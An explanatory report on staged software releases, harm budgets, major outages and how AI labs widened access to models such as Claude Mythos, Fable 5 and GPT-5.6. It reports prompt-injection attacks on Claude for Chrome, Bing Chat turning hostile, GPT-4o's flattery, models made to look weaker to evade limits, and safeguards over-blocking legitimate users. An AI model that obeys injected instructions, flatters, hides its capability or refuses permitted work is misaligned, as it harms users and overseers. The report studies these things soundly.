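| Google, rule of thumb | 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 100% of traffic | 10, 10, 10 |
| GitHub | 2%, 20%, 100% of traffic | 10, 5 |
| Microsoft Autopatch, more than 200 devices | 1%, 10%, 100% of devices | 10, 10 |
| Microsoft Autopatch, up to 200 devices | 5%, 20%, 100% of devices | 4, 5 |
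| Apple | 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 100% of users with automatic updates | 2, 2.5, 2, 2, 2.5, 2 |
| AWS, typical service | 1, 2, 5, 17, 24 regions | 2, 2.5, 3.4, 1.4 |
| Microsoft, own staff | about 1,000, then 31,000, 61,000, 91,000, 121,000, 151,000 and 181,000 devices | 31, 2.0, 1.5, 1.3, 1.2, 1.2 |

Under Google's rule of thumb, the new version has handled only about 11% of one day's normal traffic before the last step, and the first day at full release brings nine times that amount. Under Apple's schedule, it has handled 88% of a day's traffic by the same point, so the first full day brings only slightly more than all the earlier steps combined.

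Apple's release schedule advances automatically unless the developer pauses it, which they can do for up to 30 days in total. If the developer isn't monitoring the release, it reaches more users without any check. Anyone can also download the update manually on the first day.

AWS first releases a change to a region with little traffic, which limits the damage if the change is bad. The second region is busy, so customers there are likely to use every part of the new code. Going from one region to two therefore much more than doubles the number of requests the new code handles.

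Microsoft's waves for its own staff add the same number of devices each time, so each wave increases the total by a smaller proportion. The company aimed, among other things, to avoid overloading its support teams. If a support team can handle the problems from 30,000 newly updated devices at a time, equal waves of that size keep it fully occupied, while doubling the total each time would soon overload it.

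None of these companies calculates its percentages from an acceptable level of harm. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* says only that the percentages and the time between stages should depend on the service's size and risks.

### How small a canary can be

A canary has to be large enough to show the faults the team is looking for. Suppose 1% of users normally run into an error, and the team wants to know whether a new version raises this to 1.2%. The error rates of two groups of users will differ somewhat by chance even if the versions are equally good. With n users in each group and an average error rate of p, the standard error of the difference (its typical size from chance alone) is √(2p(1 − p)/n).

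Statisticians commonly ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. To meet both conditions, the true difference d must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives a rule of thumb:

users needed in each group ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / d²

| Failures under old version | Failures under new version | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | about 40 |
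| 1% | 2% | about 2,400 |
| 1% | 1.2% | about 43,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | about 2.4 million |

Teams notice a badly broken version almost at once, but they may not notice that a rare failure has doubled until millions of people have the new version. To detect a doubling, a team needs enough users to expect about 24 failures in the control group and 48 in the canary, the group that gets the new version first. This holds however rare the failure is. If a service with 10 million users starts at 0.1%, its canary has 10,000 people. With a control group of the same size, the team would reliably detect a doubling only for failures that already affect at least one user in about 400.

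A larger control group removes most of the chance variation in the control results. With a very large one, the canary needs only about half as many users. But the two groups may then differ in ways other than the software, which Spinnaker's equal-sized control group is meant to prevent.

Microsoft aims to have at least 500 devices across the first two Autopatch rings so that it can draw statistically significant conclusions about a single client organisation. An organisation needs at least 5,000 devices for 10% of them to total 500. By the rule of thumb, two groups of 500 could show that a problem had doubled only if it already affected 4% or 5% of devices.

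Adding users to a test usually improves the chance of a statistically significant result more than running the test longer. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe a poll of their colleagues at the professional network LinkedIn, which asked whether a test on 5% of users for two weeks or on 10% for one week was more likely to give a significant result. Most chose the longer test. Both produce the same number of user-weeks, but the shorter test was better for almost every measurement, because many of the same people return in the second week and add little new information. The exposure ratio doesn't capture this difference, since it treats the two tests as equal. However, only the longer test can reveal a harm that takes ten days to appear.

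A small canary release can do more damage than a large one because the harm can take longer to detect. Xu and colleagues consider a change that lowers revenue by 1%. With the change released to 10% of users, LinkedIn would not detect the loss even after two weeks, by which time it would have lost 1.4% of a day's revenue. With 50% of users, it could detect the loss in two days, after losing 1% of a day's revenue. LinkedIn therefore uses its smallest stages only to rule out serious harm, then moves to 50%, where the comparison is most precise, and stays there for at least a week.

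A steady increase in traffic can also show whether a fault grows faster than use. Google measures this by what it calls the order of the fault. Most faults are of order one and grow in line with traffic. A fault of order two, such as a request that corrupts data which a later request reads, produces about 100 times as many problems when traffic rises tenfold. A team can estimate the order as R × K / C, where R is the number of reports of the fault now arriving per hour, K is the number of hours traffic takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7, and C is the total number of reports so far. On Google's schedule, traffic grows tenfold a day, so K is 10.4. If the team has received 40 reports, a current rate of 4 an hour suggests order one, and 8 an hour suggests order two.

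### Working back from a tolerable loss

A team can decide how much harm it would accept and calculate the next share of users from that, rather than choosing a percentage by habit. Google's error budget is a simple version of this approach. A service with a target of answering 99.9% of requests may fail the other 0.1%, which over 30 days is equivalent to about 43 minutes of complete failure. If the service uses up its budget, its engineers stop making changes, apart from urgent fixes, until the service is back within budget or a new month begins.

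Suppose a team lets one release use a tenth of that budget, or 4.3 minutes, and needs an hour to detect and undo a version that fails every request. The canary can then receive at most 4.3/60, or about 7%, of traffic. If the team could undo the change in ten minutes, the limit would rise to 43%.

LinkedIn's SQR (speed, quality and risk) framework applies a similar idea to each step. It calculates risk by multiplying the size of the change's effect on the users it reaches by the share of users the feature affects and the share who will have the new version. The owner of each measurement sets the largest loss that any experiment may cause in a day. Suppose a feature lowers spending by 2% among the 10% of users who encounter it, and the limit is 0.05% of total spending. The team can give it to up to 25% of users, since 2% × 10% × 25% = 0.05%. The formula sets a minimum value for both shares,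 so that a terrible experience for a handful of people still counts as risky.

Each day, the software tests whether the risk at 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of users is within the limit and recommends the largest share that passes, so a release can skip steps. LinkedIn sets the test to accept up to a 20% chance of approving a step that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of blocking a safe one, because it can identify and stop bad experiments quickly. If the data are still inconclusive after seven days, the software recommends going ahead.

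Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments through the system. It would have expanded 71% of them to half of all users in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had actually taken. It would have stopped the other 29%, including 13% at the last stage before 50%. After one day at 5% of users, it would have recommended expanding 58% of the experiments to more users, and its advice would have been the same after a week. This shows that the recommendations are stable, but not that they catch every harmful feature.

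SQR's main weakness is that its limit applies to each day separately, with no limit on the total. An experiment that stays just under the daily limit for 12 days can do nearly 12 times the damage the limit seems to allow.

### A harm budget for the whole release

In *Balancing Risk and Reward*, Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023) first fix the total harm they will allow, then derive the size of every step from it. They define the harm to a user as how much worse that person's outcome is with the new version than it would have been with the old one. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so they estimate the difference using a randomly chosen control group.

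Before the release, the developer chooses two numbers. B, the harm budget, is the total harm that it is prepared to risk. The other number, δ, is the chance it will accept of exceeding that budget. The release meets the developer's standard if

chance that total harm reaches B ≤ δ

The developer then divides δ among the stages. If stage t may exhaust the budget with probability Δₜ, the chance of getting through all T stages is at least (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂)…(1 − Δ_T), and this must be no less than 1 − δ. With equal shares,

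Δ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T)

For δ = 5% and five stages, each stage gets about 1.02%. The developer doesn't have to fix the number of stages in advance, as long as the shares it assigns never exceed the total.

The budget itself passes from stage to stage. After each one, the developer estimates the harm done so far, and the next group may use whatever remains. To size that group, it needs the average harm per user (μ), the standard error of that average (s), and the amount by which harm varies from one user to another (σ). If m more people receive the new version, the expected extra harm is mμ, with a variance of m²s² + mσ². The first term is usually the more important in a large group, because an error in the estimated average affects everyone in the group, while individual good and bad luck partly cancels out. The next group is the largest m for which

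harm so far + mμ + z√(m²s² + mσ²) ≤ B

where z depends on the stage's share of δ, and is 2.32 for a share of 1.02%. This version is slightly simplified. The full method also allows for uncertainty about the harm already done.

For example, suppose a company is prepared to lose $10,000 over a release. It has given the new version to 1,600 people, losses vary between users with a standard deviation of $20, and the average loss is known to within a standard error of $0.50. The next group then depends on what the company has measured:

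| Average loss per user so far | Loss so far | Largest next group | Next group ÷ first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 7,900 | 4.9 |
| $1 | $1,600 | 3,500 | 2.2 |
| $2 | $3,200 | 1,900 | 1.2 |
| $5 | $8,000 | 240 | 0.15 |

The last column is the exposure ratio, which the evidence determines here. At a loss of $1 per user, the method allows 3,500 more people rather than the 8,400 that the remaining $8,400 would cover, because the estimate is uncertain. At $5, the next group has to be smaller than the first, and if the budget has run out, the method allows no more users.

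Before the first stage there are no results, so the developer has to supply an initial guess and say how uncertain that guess is. Li and colleagues' tests assumed very little prior knowledge, a budget of 500 units, a 5% tolerance and ten stages with 500 users each. Under these assumptions, their formula gives a first group of only 13 people.

The method was tested on 5,000 simulated releases in each of five situations. In four of them, the average harm per user stayed constant, although some of the data violated the method's assumptions, for example by having yes-or-no outcomes or occasional extreme values. The releases exceeded their budget about 1.2% of the time, compared with the 5% allowed, so the method is safer than the developer required and presumably slower than necessary.

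In the fifth situation, the new version became more harmful at every stage, and the method failed to keep the risk below 5%. The method assumes that the next group will fare about as well as earlier ones, so it keeps admitting too many people if harm keeps growing. The developer can hold back part of the budget for later stages. In other simulations, this sped up the release of a product that was harmful at first but later improved, because some of the budget was left for expanding the release once the product was good.

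Li and colleagues also compared their method with a real six-stage release at LinkedIn. The company's data scientists had not set a budget, but their schedule roughly matched the one the method produced with a budget of 1,500 units, a 1% tolerance and only 400 units available in the early stages. The researchers suggest that developers could use the method in reverse to work out how much harm a past schedule had implicitly accepted. This comparison is a weak test of the method because it covers a single release, the researchers had to simulate individual users from group averages, and they could choose the budget after seeing the schedule.

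The shared budget is a clear improvement over SQR because a release can't keep using a fresh allowance every day. But the method covers only the increase to half of all users. The final step, from 50% to everyone, still depends on someone's judgement of the results.

### Changes that went everywhere at once

Three large outages in 2024 and 2025 hit companies that already released software in stages. Each was caused by a file or setting that had not gone through those stages.

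CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its clients' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent Windows machines a small file describing new kinds of attack to look for. The program tried to read a 21st value from an input that contained only 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Many could not restart properly and needed repair by hand, so withdrawing the file did not fix them.

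According to CrowdStrike's post-incident review, clients could choose to run older versions of the program itself, but files of this kind went to everyone. The company has since committed to sending these files first to a canary group and then to successively wider rings, and to giving clients more control over when they receive them. The crashes began almost immediately, so even a very short first stage would have helped. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to a random 1% of the machines and waited ten minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed.

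Google Cloud's outage on 12 June 2025 began with code that had already been through a staged release. According to Google's incident report, engineers had released the code region by region from 29 May, without trouble. Only a certain kind of policy setting could trigger the faulty part, and no such setting existed yet, so the two weeks without trouble had not tested it. When somebody added a setting of that kind with blank fields on 12 June, Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the code crashed in every region. Engineers had bypassed the faulty code within about 40 minutes, though the largest region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover. Google said it would in future copy such data gradually, to leave time to detect problems, and put changes to critical programs behind switches that are off by default.

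Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. According to its post-mortem, a change in database permissions caused duplicate entries in a file used to recognise automated visitors. The file doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software that read it, causing that software to crash. Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, but it rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent each version to its whole network. For a while, good and bad files alternated, depending on which part of the database had produced them, and engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

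Cloudflare's first list of remedies focused on checking such files more strictly and being able to switch features off quickly. On 5 December, another setting that it had distributed instantly caused a second outage. The company then announced that it would release configuration changes gradually and check their effects, as it already did with software.

The advice to stage configuration changes as well as programs was not new. Google's own list of best practices calls for it, and Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices*, about its cloud service Azure, warns that every configuration change carries risk. Companies make exceptions for urgent changes, especially defences against an attack. Azure can send a change everywhere at once to fix an extremely serious weakness. AWS has a better compromise for most emergencies, which is to keep every stage but shorten the waiting times and have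 its most senior engineers review the change.

### Applying this to AI systems

AI developers can use much of this directly when they replace one model with another on their own servers. They can give the new model to a random share of users, leave the rest on the old one, and compare how often answers fail, users complain, or a coding agent deletes a file it should have kept. They can measure these harms within hours or days and quickly go back to the old model. For such a change, a harm budget is a better basis for choosing the next step than a fixed ratio.

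Developers have as much reason to stage changes to an AI system's standing instructions, the filters that block dangerous requests, and the tools it may use as they do to stage a new model. These also shape the system's behaviour, and editing any of them can affect every user at once. A stage also needs to include the situations in which the change matters. If nobody in the canary group reports a medical emergency during a week-long stage, that stage doesn't test a new rule for handling such emergencies.

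Other harms don't fit the formula. Someone who gets help with a fraud or a weapon may look like a satisfied customer in every measurement the developer collects, and the victims may never have used the system. The damage may also appear months after the canary has finished. In these cases the developer has no value for μ, and an unspent budget may only mean that nobody has found the harm yet.

The budget also depends on what the developer counts. Li and colleagues add up gains and losses, so a small benefit to thousands of users can offset a severe injury to one. That suits a company tracking revenue. For safety, the developer should set a separate budget for severe injuries, with no credit for benefits elsewhere. The more general form of the method allows this.

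The method also assumes that one person's outcome doesn't depend on who else has the system, and that the people in the next group resemble those in the last. Web companies roughly meet the second assumption by choosing users at random. AI developers often start with invited partners, who may be more careful than the public, and people who want to misuse a model may get better at it over time. Both would make harm grow from stage to stage, as it did in the simulated releases that overspent. A developer can allow for this by assuming that the next users will cause more harm than the last. In the example above, where the average loss so far is $1 per user, planning for a loss of $2 per new user reduces the next group from 3,500 people to 2,400.

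## How AI labs have widened access

AI labs usually release a new model to a group they have picked, enlarge that group once or twice, and then open the model to anyone who wants it. They seldom use a fixed schedule of percentages, although Apple and Google do so for software. In 2026 new models became good enough at finding flaws in software to worry the US government, which began to influence who got access and when.

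### Three earlier releases

OpenAI released GPT-2 in progressively larger versions, but it released DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, to progressively more people. It gave a small invited group access in April 2022 and in May began adding up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. By then users had made more than 3 million images. OpenAI said its systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those flags, which works out to no more than one image in 6,700. In July it announced that it would invite a million people within weeks, which would have taken 19 years at the earlier pace. It dropped the waiting list in September, when the system had more than 1.5 million users, and cited better filters and better ways to detect misuse.

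In February 2023 Microsoft began admitting people to Bing Chat, a chatbot attached to its search engine, and some of them found that in long conversations its replies could become hostile or romantic. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day. It raised the limits to six and 60 four days later and, after several more increases, to 30 and 300 by early June. Raising the limits resembled dose escalation in a drug trial, since the fault grew with the length of the conversation. The first increase, a ratio of 1.2, was smaller than the 1.33 of the modified Fibonacci sequence. Short gaps between steps made sense because the fault showed up within a single conversation.

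Claude for Chrome lets Anthropic's model Claude click and type in a person's web browser. Its main danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email and the model obeys them. In August 2025, Anthropic gave access to 1,000 subscribers to its most expensive individual plan. Such attacks then succeeded in 11.2% of its tests, down from 23.6% before it added defences. In November it admitted everyone on that plan and reported that about 1% of attacks succeeded against its newest model. The 11.2% and 1% rates came from different sets of attacks, and Anthropic didn't publish the number of subscribers, so these figures don't show whether the improvement offset the increase in users. If the rates were comparable, it would have offset an elevenfold increase, since the expected number of successful attacks is the number attempted times the share that succeed.

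### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and the ability to find such flaws is as useful for breaking into systems as for repairing them. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to organisations in a programme for cyber defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

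According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company expanded the programme on 2 June, after eight weeks, from roughly 50 partners to about 200, a fourfold increase. The new partners came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare, which the first group had barely covered. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before getting access.

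The main result Anthropic reported from the first stage was that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. This is good evidence that the programme was useful, but outsiders can infer little from it about whether anyone misused the model or stole access to it. Anthropic's announcement has no figure for either.

The same result is a reason to keep the steps small. Anthropic wrote that the slow part of security work was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws, because the model found them so quickly. The first partners had found about 200 serious flaws each. If the newcomers worked at the same rate, 200 organisations would find 40,000 in the next eight weeks, all of which would need repair. Anthropic doesn't say that it chose the number of new partners this way.

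Small steps had a drawback too. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If it had kept quadrupling the number of partners every eight weeks, it would have reached 200,000 after five more steps, in March 2027. It expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without adequate safeguards. If access had grown at that pace, most defenders might still have been waiting when attackers got an equivalent model.

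On 9 June, Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of Mythos, to the public. According to Reuters' *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026), the model refuses requests in risky areas such as cybersecurity, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview could upgrade to Claude Mythos 5, which lacked these restrictions. To support the public release, Anthropic cited extensive tests of whether users could get around Fable 5's restrictions. The 150 newest partners had joined only seven days earlier, so their experience can hardly have informed the decision.

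On 2 June Anthropic wrote that general release would need safeguards that were both strong and precise, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. Fable 5's safeguards seem to have avoided the need for precision by blocking much of the field, including legitimate questions from students and defenders.

The size of this step depends on which harm one counts. Suppose 20,000 people at the 200 organisations had used Mythos, and 20 million people then used Fable 5. For ordinary faults, such as bad advice or broken code, the expansion ratio would be 1,000. For help with cyberattacks, it would be 1 as long as the block worked, because no new user could get such help. If one user in 1,000 found a way round the block, another 20,000 people would gain the dangerous ability without being vetted, and the ratio would rise to 2. A small error in estimating how well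 the block works therefore makes a large difference to the size of the step.

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the directive required Anthropic to cut off foreign access on national security grounds, and that Anthropic disputed the order but took the models offline. Anthropic presumably cut off all users because it could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones.

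Access returned in stages. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. That is about half as many organisations as Anthropic had given access to before the directive.

### OpenAI's trusted users and GPT-5.6

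OpenAI dealt with the same danger by checking users' identities. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work, and added levels to its existing Trusted Access for Cyber programme so that people who pass stricter checks get more powerful tools. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

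The two programmes are more similar than they look from the numbers alone. OpenAI started with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and expected its checks to take time. GPT-5.4-Cyber was also a different model from Mythos Preview, so OpenAI didn't necessarily accept more risk by planning for a larger group. In such a programme, the size of each step depends partly on how quickly the company can check applicants, and the final number admitted depends on how many pass.

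OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, in two stages. On 26 June, at the US government's request, it gave the model and two smaller versions only to selected partners, whose names it shared with officials. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as a small group of trusted partners but does not give their number. Roytburg and Nolan add that the government gave feedback on the names and that OpenAI expected the list to grow the following week. OpenAI launched the model publicly 13 days later, on 9 July.

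OpenAI based its case for safety mostly on its safeguards. It had trained the model to refuse prohibited requests, added software that checks answers as the model writes them, and set up reviews of suspicious accounts. To find weaknesses, it used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on high-end AI chips to run automated attempts to get round these protections. The model had also stayed below the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety policy. The model found bugs in the browsers Chromium and Firefox but did not turn them into a complete, working attack on its own.

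OpenAI also wanted to learn from the preview whether its protections got in the way of legitimate work. A small stage works well for this. If the filters wrongly block 5% of ordinary requests, a few hundred users will soon notice, and the developer can correct the filters before millions of people run into the problem. However, trusted partners are much less likely to reveal how a determined attacker would behave.

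OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level, and that paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get it over the following week. Business customers and subscribers on $100 or $200 monthly plans began to receive it a day after the announcement, according to *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026).

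OpenAI thus planned to release the model it rated as more dangerous over about a week, compared with 13 days for GPT-5.6. This could be reasonable if better safeguards more than offset the model's greater ability. Horne reports that Astra was harder to trick into breaking its rules than GPT-5.6 Sol. But moving from one subscription plan to the next within days leaves little time to learn anything between steps, and the price of a subscription is a poor measure of how far to trust the subscriber.

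### The steps compared

| Release | Date of step | Access before and after | Expansion ratio | Time since previous stage began | Evidence or reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | July 2022 | Invited preview, then 1 million invitations | Starting number not published | About 9 weeks | Better filters and monitoring |
| DALL·E 2 | September 2022 | Over 1.5 million users, then anyone | No upper limit | About 10 weeks | Better filters and detection of misuse |
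| Bing Chat | February to June 2023 | 5, rising to 30 questions per conversation | 6 in total | About 15 weeks for all steps | Users' feedback |
| Claude for Chrome | November 2025 | 1,000 subscribers, then everyone on one plan | Number not published | About 13 weeks | Fewer successful attacks in tests |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | From April 2026 | Vetted users, then thousands of people and hundreds of teams (planned) | Starting number not published | Gradual | Identity checks and monitoring |
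| Claude Mythos Preview | 2 June 2026 | About 50, then about 200 organisations | 4 | 8 weeks | Flaws found; security requirements for partners |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | About 200 organisations with Mythos, then the public | Probably thousands in users; about 1 for cyber uses if the block holds | 1 week | Tests of the block |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | All users, then none | 0 | 3 days | Government directive |
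| Claude Mythos 5 | 26 June 2026 | None, then over 100 US institutions | About 0.5 compared with the group before the directive | 2 weeks | Government permission |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | Small group of partners, then the public | Starting number not published; very large | 13 days | Safeguards; further government tests |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Business and highest-paying customers, then all paying users and the API | Not published | Days | Safeguards |

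Most of these releases have one or two limited stages, followed by a public release that multiplies the number of users by hundreds or thousands. The earlier increases are much smaller. Mythos Preview's fourfold expansion is similar to the steps that software companies use, and Bing Chat's increases were smaller than that. Labs generally justify the public release with evidence about safeguards, but they rarely report how many uses the earlier stage produced or how many went wrong. OpenAI's figures for DALL·E 2 in May 2022 are an exception.

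The labs could not have justified such jumps by counting clean uses. In the earlier harm budget example, a first group of 1,600 people with no average loss allowed a second group only 4.9 times as large, so a ratio of 1,000 would need some other kind of evidence.

Tests of safeguards are better evidence about deliberate misuse than a partner stage is. Hardly anyone at a vetted partner is trying to plan an attack, so even a long partner stage includes almost no attempts at misuse. Human and automated testers make many attempts to defeat the safeguards in a short time. But the public includes far more people, with other methods and more patience, so in practice the safeguards get their largest test in the first weeks after a public launch. OpenAI acknowledges that no evaluation can cover every real situation, and maintains a process for fixing newly discovered ways around its protections.

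The jump also brings in a new kind of user as well as more users. Releasing first to a random sample of ordinary accounts would separate the two changes. In the example above, 1% of Fable 5's 20 million users would be 200,000 people. A week's release to them would have shown how ordinary users, including some ill-intentioned ones, behave with the block in place, while the rest waited a week. Such a stage would also help with faults unrelated to forbidden topics, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

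### The government's part in setting steps

The US government influenced the 2026 releases without a general rule for doing so. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking agencies to set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before wider release. The order ruled out mandatory licences. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

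OpenAI said its preview of GPT-5.6 was voluntary. It complied with the request because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. But it objected to making the process a long-term default, arguing that this would keep the best tools from users, developers, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. A competitor had lost access to its own market two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had reason to take the request seriously.

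Officials and reporters disagree about how the preview ended. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* cites a source who said the broad launch got a green light after tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and meetings with OpenAI's experts. A White House official replied that no permission was "required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases. The two accounts could both be true if OpenAI had the legal right to launch but preferred to wait until the government was satisfied.

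There is a reasonable case for government involvement. People outside the lab bear much of the harm from a cyberattack, so a lab in a commercial race may choose larger steps than the public would accept. Officials may also know about threats that the lab does not. But critics objected to how the government intervened in June. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called it a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, complained that it had no consistent rules. Others warned that, without published criteria or a right of appeal, officials could favour some companies over others.

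The lack of criteria also makes the steps hard to learn from. Staged release works best when everyone knows beforehand which results will permit the next step. The government let OpenAI proceed after 13 days and let Anthropic restore access to about 100 institutions after 14 days, but it named no test result that would have justified admitting 500 institutions or waiting a month. If the framework under the executive order specified such results, companies could plan their stages around them. The 30-day maximum limits how long a company waits but doesn't affect how many people it admits afterwards.

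### Steps in capability

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how much ability can increase from one generation of models to the next. These limits would apply while a lab develops a model, before any outside user has it.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Models learn to predict during pretraining, the first and usually largest part of their training, by guessing the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. To score a model, researchers show it text that it has not seen and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

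log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on token prediction and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, where lower is better. If these scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to a little over 45%, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Over the same period, the models went from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and results on open mathematical problems.

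Pachocki proposes that developers promise not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The labs would then set another limit. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be, and expects current methods of checking models to work less well (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

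Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises two principles. The limits on how far AI may exceed human ability can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a lab should have to show that it has adequate safeguards before it passes each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

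Neither OpenAI proposal says how far apart successive limits should be. This step size determines how much new ability a lab may add before it has to show that its safeguards still work. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of where new abilities may appear, not a proposed limit. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rule.

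Choosing the distance would be hard because nobody knows how much more dangerous a given fall in the score makes a model. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would raise the typical probability of the correct token only from 45% to 50%. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. A small change in the score might make a very large difference, whereas doubling the size of GPT-2 sometimes changed little.

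Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own scores and welcomed shared measures, but argued that perplexity is a flawed basis for a limit because it measures a model before reinforcement learning, a later part of training that rewards successful results and teaches models to write code, solve scientific problems and act as assistants. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes two further problems Anthropic raised. A limit on pretraining would give labs a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and labs could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

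A pretraining score can fail to reflect large gains in capability, as OpenAI's own models show. Lorica points out that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had similar pretraining scores but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress without a single gate. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness in his essay, and it is presumably one reason he wants other measurements as well.

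Labs also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same 100-word passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 130 for each. If one lab's software splits the passage into 130 tokens and another's splits it into 160, the first model scores 1.00 and the second 0.81. That gap is as large as the improvement OpenAI reported from GPT-3.5 to models scoring 0.8. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's models would look closer to a common limit because they use more tokens per word. The labs could avoid the problem by dividing the total by the number of characters and testing every model on the same text.

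Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit despite these faults. They think a competent outside body could create a shared test and catch most attempts to cheat. It would have to look for models that a lab had made to appear worse than they are. Their extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be highly capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any token containing that letter.

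Their more serious worry, which Anthropic shares, is that labs would keep inventing better training methods while the limit was in place. When the labs lifted the limit, or one of them broke it, they could use all of those methods at once. If new methods would lower the score by 0.05 a year and the limit lasted two years, removing it outright would allow the score to fall by 0.10 in one step. If the labs instead lowered the limit by 0.02 at a time, they would have to stop and show adequate safeguards five times over the same distance.

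## What a stage without incidents shows

Before a lab releases a model to the public, it has often run a few weeks of limited use with no serious incidents reported. This is some evidence of safety, but the stage may have been too small to reveal rare harms. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses, for example, would probably not appear in 10,000. A developer can use fairly simple probability to calculate how common a harm could still be after a stage without incidents, and how large a next step that record supports.

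### The rule of three

Suppose that every exposure has the same small chance p of causing an incident, and that exposures don't affect one another. The chance that n exposures in a row are all clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high value of p would make a long clean run very unlikely, so the developer can rule high values out. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains satisfies

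(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Take natural logarithms of both sides. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

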